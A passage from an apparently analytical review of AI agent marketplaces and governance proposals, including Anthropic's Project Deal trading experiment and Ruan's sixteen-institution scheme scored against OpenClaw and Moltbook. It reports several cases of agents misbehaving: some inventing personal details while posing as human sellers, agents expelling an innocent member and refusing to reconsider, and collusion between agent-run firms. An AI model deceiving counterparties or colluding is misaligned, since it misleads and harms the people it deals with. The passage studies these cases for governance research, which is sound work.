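Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained on Slack without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

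Few formal rules governed the bargaining, but human institutions supported the market. Anthropic employed every participant, ran every agent and settled the accounts afterwards. The employees exchanged the goods in person and would meet again at work. Unlike the agents in Ng and Shen's market, these agents could not take payment and withhold the goods. Anthropic reports no fraud, but this is weak evidence of how the same agents would trade among strangers. Some agents did invent details about their lives, such as a recent move to a new home, apparently because the model was playing the part of a human seller.

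Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The average price was about $20. Employees still rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

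Bargaining well breaks no rule, so this isn't misconduct. But it exposes a weakness in enforcement that relies on complaints, because people who don't notice a loss won't report it. The experiment can't show what the human institutions contributed, since they were the same in every version.

### A proposal for sixteen institutions

Internet-wide agent societies have no common employer to supervise them. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes institutions for them based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that a lasting society must obtain resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these tasks into four, which gives 16 institutions, including a legislature, a court and a body that certifies agents.

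Ruan then asks four yes-or-no questions about each institution: whether it has the necessary infrastructure, whether it actively does its job, whether it coordinates with the other institutions, and whether its operations rest on stated values or principles. For OpenClaw and the services around it, including Moltbook, the answer was yes to 12 of the 64 questions, or 19 percent. Stricter and looser scoring gave 17 and 30 percent. Nine of the 12 yes answers were about infrastructure, and none were about coordination or values. Enforcement scored two out of four and the courts scored zero, which Ruan compares to "a city with police but no courts".

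Ruan argues that informal correction is too unreliable to fill the gaps, but the evidence cited is thin. It consists of Manik and Wang's warnings, which Ruan considers contested because Moltbook's feed may have influenced which posts drew responses, and the finding that 93 percent of comments got no reply. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with Reddit supports the argument better, but their test of what agents could see suggests a much smaller remedy, showing agents the replies to their posts.

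The proposal starts with a constitution and a membership system with graduated sanctions, then adds tests for new agents and continuous monitoring, then courts, and finally economic rules. Ruan warns that sanctions without courts could exclude agents and leave them no way to appeal. The proposed order risks this, since sanctions would arrive two stages before courts. In the AI Village, agents have already expelled an innocent member and refused to reconsider.

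Nobody has tested the full design. Ruan calls it a way of organizing the problem rather than a falsifiable claim, and accepts that another theory would produce a different list. Ruan also acknowledges that the plan doesn't specify how to protect each institution from people who build agents to exploit it. The scores measure which institutions exist, not how agents behave, so they can't show that a higher score would mean less misconduct.

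Ruan treats two incidents as symptoms of missing institutions. In one, an attacker published 1,184 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw agents. This might have been harder if publishers had needed a lasting identity and a deposit they could lose. In the other, Moltbook exposed 1.5 million agents' access tokens through an unsecured database, a leak that ordinary security work could have prevented.

Ruan also cites the experiment in *Institutional AI*, where automatic fines reduced collusion between firms. That result supports monitoring and sanctions, but it doesn't show that an agent society needs the other institutions on the list. Moltbook could test those one at a time. For example, it could introduce an appeals process in randomly chosen communities and compare conduct there with the rest.
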